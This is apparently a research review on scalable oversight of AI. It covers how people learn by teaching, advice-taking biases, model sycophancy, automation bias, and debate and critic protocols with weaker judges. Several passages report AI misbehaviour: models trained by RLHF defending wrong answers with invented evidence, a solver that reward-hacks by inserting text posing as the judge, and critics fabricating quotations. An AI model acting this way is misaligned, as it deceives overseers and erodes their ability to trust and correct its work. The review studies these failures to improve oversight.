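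But explanations from an AI aren't always misleading. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who had no idea how to solve a problem were better at judging the AI's answer with an explanation than without one. People who could solve the problem did best when they saw only the solution. Those in between did best with arguments both for and against the answer, and the least helpful explanation for them was a summary of the AI's reasoning. Arguments on both sides leave the reader something to work out, which may be why they were more useful to people who knew enough to weigh them.

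An overseer who writes the explanation therefore has to find out whether they can, while one who asks a model to draft it and then signs it does not, even though the record would look the same in both cases.

### What happens to people who teach an AI

Some studies have tested people who teach language models, but those people were students, not overseers. In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), students guided a ChatGPT agent through programming problems in plain language. The researchers told the students they were responsible for getting the agent's code to pass an automatic checker. These students learned more than students who watched online videos. The comparison doesn't show that teaching caused the difference, because the students with the agent also practised on problems and found out whether the code worked.

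*Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) compared teaching an AI with learning from one. Thirty-six computer science students taught one topic to a version of GPT-4o set up to act as if it knew nothing about it, and had GPT-4o tutor them on another. The results of a multiple-choice quiz afterwards were inconclusive.

The students' messages did differ in how often they showed intellectual humility, such as admitting a gap in one's knowledge or being open to correction. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify these messages, which made up an average of 24 per cent of a student's messages when the AI was the tutor and 10 per cent when the student was. Arun and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to be unsure when they are the learner.

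That would be a bad habit in an overseer, whose doubts are often the most useful thing they can report. But the students may have had just as many doubts while teaching and not mentioned them, since a learner naturally asks questions and a teacher answers them. Every student also taught before being tutored, so the order could explain some of the difference.

Training an AI can change people's own choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. They ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news item from their university. People who thought their choices would train an AI gave up money to reject unfair offers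 more often than people who didn't. They kept doing so when they played again, knowing they were no longer training anything.

The change lasted, but it isn't clearly an improvement, because the game has no correct answer. It also means that developers who want to know what people prefer may instead learn what people think an AI should be taught.

The task also didn't seem to make people think harder. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which accepting unfair offers would earn people more money both now and in a later session with the AI. People still rejected them, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. But people could also have thought carefully and decided that fairness was worth losing the money. Participants gave only their decisions, and writing out their reasons might have led them to decide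 differently.

### Skills after working with an AI

Overseers also need to keep the skills that let them spot mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code for their two tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, where one of the researchers works, the developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most needed for reviewing an AI's work. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

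How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while those who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86 per cent. But only 26 people had the assistant, and they fell into six such groups. They also chose how to use it, so the ones who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

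*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in larger experiments. In one, 585 people worked on fraction problems, and some could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| Use of AI during practice | Problems solved afterwards without AI |
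|---|---|
| No access to AI | 77% |
| Access to AI, all participants | 71% |
| Mostly asked for answers | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had access but reported not using it | 89% |

The first two rows compare randomly assigned groups, so they show an effect of having the AI, though a small one. The rest depend on what people chose to do. The groups scored similarly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions.

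Other experiments also suggest that it matters who does the thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later skill at logic puzzles was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they had done than to how often they had asked the AI for help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

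*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) finds only one sufficiently large randomised trial that compares AI assistants that leave the thinking to people with assistants that take it over, and then tests how people do without AI. That trial took place in secondary schools. The people in all these studies were also using AI to get something done, while an overseer's task is to judge the AI.

### An experiment on overseers

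None of these studies tests whether writing explanations, rubrics or critiques for a model improves the writer's own judgement. An experiment could do so with programmers who review code written by an AI. Researchers would plant errors in the code that the reviewers often miss, so that the researchers know the right answers and the reviewers don't. They would assign reviewers at random to one of four groups:

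| What reviewers write | Do they expect a model to learn from it? | Do they see how the model does afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Yes | No |
| Verdict and explanation | No | No |
| Verdict and explanation | Yes | No |
| Verdict and explanation | Yes | Yes |

Comparing reviewers who write only verdicts with those who also explain them for a model would show whether explaining helps. If reviewers who explain for a model did better than those who write the same kind of explanation for a file, that would be evidence of a protégé effect, particularly if they also spent longer studying the code. Seeing the model's later attempts could also help reviewers by showing which part of their explanation was at fault, as a wrong answer from Betty's Brain does for a pupil.

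All the groups should have the same total time, so those who write only verdicts would review more code. Reviewers should know what they will have to write before they start reading, because students who taught unexpectedly learned no more than those who only studied. A few weeks later, everyone would look for errors in new code, without using AI or writing explanations, and say how sure they were of each verdict. Their confidence matters as well as their accuracy, because defending a wrong verdict in writing could make a reviewer more attached to it.

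If explaining helped reviewers as much as peer tutoring helps tutors, with an effect size of about 0.35, the experiment would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Researchers should also measure how much the model improves with each kind of feedback, because explanations that teach the reviewer a lot might not improve the model at all. A developer deciding whether to pay for explanations would need to know both results.

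## Which psychological barriers between human teachers and learners also appear with AI?

Barriers that come from misjudging who is likely to be right often appear with AI too, though the error can be in the opposite direction. People usually give advice too little weight, while language models often abandon a right answer because someone disagreed with it. Embarrassment and fear of failure don't affect the calculations that train a model, but they can affect the people who supervise it.

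Psychologists separate informational influence, in which people treat someone else's answer as evidence, from normative influence, in which they feel pressure to agree. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) argues that language models don't experience approval or embarrassment as people do. When a model goes along with others, the cause must be something else, such as a learned rule of thumb or an estimate of who is reliable.

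### How much weight people give to advice

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people favour their own opinion over an adviser's, a habit it calls egocentric discounting. People also quickly form a view of an adviser, and advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) measured the discounting by asking 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student then saw another student's estimate and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy.

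weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first guesses 1905, sees an adviser's guess of 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years toward it, a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the experiment. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable, and Yaniv calculated that the best weights averaged 0.44. The advice still cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Giving it more weight would have improved accuracy only slightly, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

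Students who knew more gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. The lower weight is sensible if the adviser knows less than the student. For example, if their errors are independent and average out to zero, but the adviser's are typically twice as large, the best weight for the advice is 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2. A strong model with a weak supervisor is in a similar position, so discounting the supervisor's advice is a barrier only if the model also ignores the supervisor when the supervisor is right.

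Yaniv doubts that the students discounted advice out of pride, because they answered privately and didn't have to justify themselves. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If that is the cause, a learner without pride could have the same problem.

People also respond to how others describe the adviser. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 sets of data from about 17,000 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, people moved their answers 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good. Once the analysis accounted for these descriptions, the advice's actual accuracy didn't predict how much people used it. Most of the studies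 used numerical estimates from anonymous advisers, so they are weak evidence of how students respond when they have to take advice from a classmate with worse grades.

### Models overreact to disagreement, then cling to their answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. They had invented the other model, so they could vary its answer and accuracy freely.

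They compared Gemma's change in confidence with the change that Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would recommend. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees:

new confidence = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. On average, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as recommended, which in this example would lower its confidence to 0.37 and make it switch. Even when advisers were right only half the time, no better than guessing between two options, it usually switched to their answer unless its confidence was above about 0.77. Its reactions to advice that agreed with it were close to the recommended size.

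In that version of the experiment, Gemma could not see its first answer. When it could, as in an ordinary conversation, it switched after opposing advice only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing its own answer made the model more confident even when the adviser contributed nothing. The two biases nearly cancelled out, and after opposing advice Gemma was slightly more confident in its first answer than it should have been.

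Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. In an easy task, picking which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, and Gemma corrected the mistake in most cases. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their earlier answers more when they could see those answers.

So this model overreacts to disagreement, while people underreact. But whether it changes its mind too often also depends on whether it can see what it said before.

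### When changing an answer helps

A learner who often gives way could still benefit, if most of the answers it gives up are wrong. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out how selective a model has to be. On yes-or-no questions, changing answers raises accuracy only if:

share of wrong answers changed / share of right answers changed > share right at first / share wrong at first

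Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If it changes 10 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, it loses 9 and gains 2, so its score falls to 83. To break even, it would have to change wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones. Indiscriminate criticism therefore does more harm to a better learner, which is a serious problem when the learner is stronger than its critic.

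Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. After the model answered, another assistant "specialized in the domain" gave the opposite answer without any reasons. All five models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but still lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. In a smaller test that included four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

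*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that models can become more selective about which answers they change if they have room to reason. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B began with about 66 per cent right, so to improve its accuracy it had to change wrong answers roughly 1.9 times as readily as right ones.

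| Longest reply allowed | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 1.5 | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 3.2 | +5.7 points |

With longer replies, the model dropped more right answers but corrected many more wrong ones. A larger Qwen model also went from losing accuracy to gaining it. The exception was OLMo 2 7B, which may have lost a little accuracy on an easier test even with long replies.

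Extra reasoning probably helps most when a model can work out the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging models' answers to short factual questions without giving a reason made them drop right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Rethinking a date is unlikely to help someone who never knew it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that groups of models that agreed on a wrong answer misled other models more than groups that agreed on a right answer corrected them. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably fix this.

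Stronger models also differ widely in how they react to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a line in which the user objected. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of objection had much effect on Claude Opus 5. A model's reaction to an opposing opinion barely predicted its reaction to a question.

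They also gave some of the models arithmetic problems, where a change of answer could be right or wrong. When users objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. Haiku dropped right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion.

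### Good corrections that models don't use

Models can also fail to act on correct criticism. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing that answer. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition maths problems, even the best remained 15 to 25 per cent below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often repeated the same one or two wrong options.

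Another model sorted the remaining errors by cause. For the two Claude 3.7 models in the study, it attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these errors, depending on the test, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. "Resistance" may be too strong, since a model that understood a correction but couldn't carry it out would look much the same. The models' confidence in their first answers didn't explain the failures either, though it should have if confidence were making them dismiss the feedback. The experiment also couldn't show any harm from deference, because the models only reconsidered wrong answers.

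Feedback still helps in many cases. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve flawed replies with and without feedback. In one comparison, a small model fixed 26 per cent of the problems alone and 53 per cent with feedback, while a large model went from 70 to 89 per cent. The large model gained less because it found more of the problems itself, but it fixed some only with feedback.

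The human tendency to discount advice appears in AI in a different form. When someone disagrees without giving reasons, people tend to dismiss the objection too readily, whereas models often defer too readily. Yet models may still fail to benefit from a detailed and accurate correction. A weak supervisor can therefore make a strong model worse with an unfounded objection, and may get only part of the benefit of a good explanation.

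All of this evidence comes from conversations, whereas in fine-tuning, developers decide how much weight the supervisor's labels get. In their confidence method, Burns and colleagues gave weak labels a weight of 0.25 for the largest models, which happens to be close to the 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave to advice.

### Status works on models too

Bajaj and Tiganj told four models how other people or models had answered the same yes-or-no question, but gave no reasons. They chose these answers at random, so the answers were right only half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after being told that nine experts, or nine other language models, had agreed on it.

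| Type of question | Wrong without advice, range across models | Wrong after nine "experts" | Wrong after nine "LLMs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 37% | 16% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 4–11% | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 64% | 39% |

Nine wrong experts had a large effect on the tested model's answers, much larger than that of nine wrong language models. Friends had about as little influence as other models. When an expert and a language model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it sided with the expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases. The tested models could reply only "yes" or "no", so they had no room to reason about whether the experts were right.

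*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar hierarchy using four levels of claimed expertise. Tang and Lin provide the cleanest test, because they attributed the same argument to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist. The specialist label raised the rate at which three models changed their answers by 4 to 6 points. The average increase for four newer models was 2 points, so the effect may be shrinking.

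Status therefore affects models as well as people. Both respond to how an adviser is described, even when the description may have no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. A weak supervisor's influence thus depends heavily on its label. A strong model might follow a mistaken person too readily if the prompt calls that person an expert, and pay little attention to a smaller model that is right.

### Correcting someone who seems to know better

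Supervisors have the opposite problem when they spot a mistake by someone they consider more able, because they have to trust their own judgement enough to object. Singh's physics students didn't always manage this, since pairs lost 22 per cent of the answers that only one partner had got right alone. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues also suggests that objecting is difficult, since people moved almost halfway towards the views of advisers who sounded good.

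Part of this reluctance should disappear with an AI, because a person can correct a chatbot without offending it or losing its respect. People will still suspect that the AI knows better, and this suspicion may grow as models become more capable. An overseer who doesn't understand a step in a model's proof can't easily tell whether the step is wrong or just too advanced to follow. None of these studies tested people who had to correct a more capable AI, so the conclusion that this barrier carries over to human overseers is an inference.

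If the supervisor is a model, its reluctance to object may depend on how the prompt describes the system it is checking. Based on the results on experts and other language models, it would probably object less often to work from a "specialist" than to the same work from "another LLM". Developers can easily test this by changing only the label. It is harder to hide from human overseers that they are checking a powerful AI.

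### Trusting the machine

Over-reliance on automated advice also affects people with real expertise. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

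This seems to contradict the finding that people give advice too little weight. However, an AI's suggestion can be the first opinion a person sees, whereas Yaniv's students had already committed to an answer. People also rely more on sources they believe are good. Bajaj and Tiganj mention earlier research in which people trusted automated aids too much in some cases and too little in others.

Favourable opinions of an AI don't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with a language model or another person how to divide a donation. They rated the language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but final decisions didn't differ between the two groups, or from those of people who received no advice. A decision about giving has no correct answer, and people may hold firmer views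 about it than about a medical image. To measure over-reliance, researchers should record what overseers approve as well as how much they say they trust the model.

This barrier applies directly to human overseers of AI, because they use automated advice whenever the model explains or checks its own work. When the supervisor is a model, the nearest equivalent is the deference to "experts" described above, since nine other language models had much less influence.

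### Training that rewards convincing mistakes

A teacher may give good marks to a fluent wrong answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those marks also train the model to produce more such answers. Suppose evaluators approve 20 per cent of clumsy wrong answers and 60 per cent of polished ones. A model that can't find the right answer then earns three times as much reward, on average, by polishing the wrong one. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

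Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect in an ordinary version of such training. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

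The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read, or passed the few tests the evaluators wrote. The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but people who check large amounts of AI work will often be in a hurry too.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help. In the 2026 experiment on false trust, people who could solve a problem themselves judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw only the solution. A persuasive argument gives the overseer a second thing to evaluate, and the model may be better at arguing than the overseer is at finding the flaw.

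Models that act as evaluators have a similar weakness. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises along with misleading suggestions from a user. Two kinds of wrong suggestion lowered their performance by 11 and 7 per cent on average. A wrong solution written by another model lowered it by 34 per cent. Some of the models that did best without misleading suggestions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, were among the most vulnerable to them, so choosing a more capable evaluator may not solve the problem.

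A mistaken argument can also make a model less likely to correct its own error. Huang and Zhang put wrong answers into Claude Sonnet 4.6's side of a conversation, sometimes with a derivation that contained one false step. When a user questioned the answer, the model was less likely to give it up if it came with a derivation, although it still corrected many of the mistakes. Further tests with another model gave mixed results.

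Fluent mistakes can persuade an AI's evaluator as they can a teacher, and the risk is greater with AI. A student who bluffs can fool one teacher for a while, but training can try millions of answers on an evaluator and reinforce the mistakes the evaluator misses. The misleading critiques from weak models are a smaller risk because nobody had trained those models to persuade.

### What training does without motives

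Pupils who taught an agent worked harder because, it seems, they felt responsible for it and could bear to look at its mistakes. Motives like these affect whether a person keeps studying, asks for help or admits an error. Gradient training, the method behind fine-tuning, doesn't depend on such choices. A program compares the model's output with the target and calculates an error called the loss. It then adjusts each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

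new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The gradient shows how much the loss would rise if a model parameter rose slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.2. The loss, as usually measured, is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. If the adjustments raise the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. The calculation is the same whether the label came from an expert or a much weaker model, unless developers include the label's source in the training data or weight the labels differently. The model cannot refuse to learn from an example, and developers decide how many examples it sees.

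Fear of failure, embarrassment and responsibility have no counterpart in the gradient calculation. Something similar could more easily arise in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own attempts. A model that stopped early on hard problems would have fewer successful attempts to learn from, much as an anxious student who avoids difficult exercises gets less practice.

Human supervisors still have all of these motives. The students admitted gaps in their knowledge less often when they taught an AI than when the AI taught them. A supervisor who is embarrassed not to understand a model's work might approve it instead of asking for help, even though the model does not affect the supervisor's reputation.

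### How to look for a functional equivalent

A model could still have a functional equivalent of a motive, meaning an internal state that arises in similar circumstances and affects behaviour in similar ways, whether or not the model feels anything. Responsibility, for example, arises when someone else depends on the work, and it increases effort. To test for an equivalent in a model, researchers could ask it to study a text and write notes, telling it one of three things: that a student model will learn only from the notes, that the model writing them will take a test, or that the notes are for an archive. All other instructions, including length limits, should be the same.

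If the model checked more facts and corrected more of its errors when a student depended on it, that would be behavioural evidence of a protégé effect. The difference should shrink if the student also has a reliable textbook. It should also persist when the wording changes, since a model could be imitating how conscientious teachers write. Longer notes full of remarks about how much the student matters wouldn't be evidence of the effect.

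A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence. In Lee's experiments, OLMo 2 7B opened about 80 per cent of its replies to a challenge with an apology or a concession such as "You're right", but it dropped only a fifth of its right answers. Insults are a slightly better test, because a model with something like a fear of disapproval should respond to hostility. Huang and Zhang's two insulting messages moved the models less than polite disagreement did. That counts against a simple tendency to appease angry users, though people sometimes become more stubborn when insulted.

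Stronger evidence would come from finding activity inside the model that appears when a student depends on the work, and showing that suppressing it removes the extra effort but leaves other abilities intact. Lee's attempt to stop models from giving in shows why researchers need to check those other abilities. Adding a pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. The pattern evidently affected all changes of mind, at least when the model had to answer without reasoning, so it couldn't be a specific equivalent of fear or deference.

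### The barriers compared

| Barrier | Human evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice too little weight | Average weight of 0.27 in Yaniv's first study | Gemma overreacted to disagreement but clung to answers it could see; other models failed to use accurate feedback | Carries over in altered form |
| Judging advice by status | People moved 32% towards advisers who sounded poor and 48% towards those who sounded good | Models followed wrong "experts" more than wrong "LLMs" | Carries over |
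| Reluctance to correct someone more able | Pairs of students lost 22% of the answers that one partner had right | No direct test with overseers; models defer to an expert label | Probably carries over |
| Over-reliance on automation | Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% right when the suggestion was wrong | Human overseers use automated advice themselves; model supervisors may defer to "experts" | Carries over for people |
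| Persuasion by fluent mistakes | Evaluators accepted 18 to 24 points more wrong answers after training | Wrong solutions by other models cut performance by 34% | Carries over in a stronger form |
| Fear of failure, embarrassment and responsibility | Pupils with an agent worked harder and said they felt responsible | Gradient training doesn't use motives; nobody has shown a functional equivalent | No counterpart in gradient training |

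## Which oversight designs use these findings, and what did tests of them show?

Weaker judges often do better when two strong models debate in front of them than when one model gives them advice. Debate is less clearly better than leaving the judge alone, especially when the judge has all the information but understands it less well than the models do. Two other designs, giving people an AI assistant and training models to write checkable solutions, have also worked in some tests. None of these designs came from research on teaching, but parts of each resemble teaching.

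### Two models argue and a weaker judge decides

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and a judge who is less able or less well informed picks one. Like the students who held different wrong rules about decimals, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that is wrong in half the cases.

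*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text.

| What the judge had | People's accuracy | Language models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
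| One-sided advice | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This raised model judges' accuracy in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more. It lowered their accuracy under one-sided advice, where the lone adviser became better at defending wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier trials with people, many mistakes under one-sided advice happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

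Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. This is surprising because tutees' questions contribute a lot to the success of peer tutoring. Perhaps the opposing debater had already raised the points a judge would have asked about.

The debaters in this experiment were "stronger" only because they had read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with judges of varying ability. Debate beat one-sided advice on all of them, but such advice is easy to beat when half of it is wrong. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

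They also let the models choose which answer to defend. With a single adviser, judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made the comparison fairer by not forcing any model to defend an answer it thought was wrong. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The last column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of its F1 score for recognising right solutions and its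 F1 score for recognising wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solved alone | Judge solved alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
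| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |

The gains did not shrink as the gap between the models grew. The two pairs with the widest gaps gained a lot, though they also had a different task. Elasky and colleagues argue that for the judge to gain, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pair. When the judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had written. Similarly, the children in the balance beam task who adopted a partner's worse rule had accepted an argument they could not test.

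With only five pairs, other explanations are possible. In their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers describe the result in terms of the minimum ability the judge needs.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique worked as well as a longer debate with rebuttals, so the method can use much less computation.

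### Debate as a way to train models

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, using as the judge a smaller Gemini model that solved 66.7 per cent of such problems itself. In the debate version, they also trained the Flash model to criticise its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes approved it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

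Without a critic, the solver learned to add text written as if it came from the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such text. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap, using the score of the model trained without a critic as the baseline: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45. The usual formula uses the weak supervisor's own score as the baseline, which gives (74.7 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.75 with the critic and 0.56 without. The higher peak matters less than the lack of a decline, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

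To widen the gap between solver and judge, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge sooner. Letting the solver answer the critique restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. A weaker judge may therefore need more debate, even though extra rounds added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

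However, the critics often invented quotations from the solution when they faced the weakened judge. In early trials without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned to do so only slowly, although it could itself learn to recognise the truth.

Debate can also improve a weak supervisor before it labels anything. In Lang, Huang and Li (2025), *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 14-billion-parameter model debates both sides of each question. Four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model train on correct answers with different debates attached. These copies then label new questions, and the strong model trains on the average of their labels.

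| Test | Weak supervisor | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels improved by debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Anthropic HH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

In Lang and colleagues' tests, the share of the gap recovered rose from between 30 and 51 per cent to between 57 and 77 per cent. Because the gaps were so small, this meant only about one more right answer in every hundred. On the last test, even the ceiling was about the score that guessing would give. A single weak model with debates did little better than ordinary weak labels, and averaging four models that had all trained on the same debates added little more. Most of the gain came from averaging models that had trained on different debates. Lang and colleagues don't report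 what averaging would have done without debates. They also didn't test a wider gap, so their results don't show whether the gain would shrink.

### People with help on tasks beyond them

An overseer could also work with an AI assistant. To test this before AI surpasses every expert, researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. They then check whether ordinary people with the model's help can match the specialists. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

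Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, using known answers in place of specialists. People questioned a model that had not been told which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that these human-model teams answered questions better than either people or models alone, but that other studies found that the benefits of such teamwork depend heavily on the task.

Other experiments gave people arguments or critiques instead of a conversation. According to Kenton and colleagues' 2024 review, arguments from human debaters did not significantly improve judges' answers about long texts in two 2022 experiments. Critiques have worked better. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote answers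 that were harder to criticise but were better critics themselves, so a wider gap between person and model makes the person's task harder but also improves the available help.

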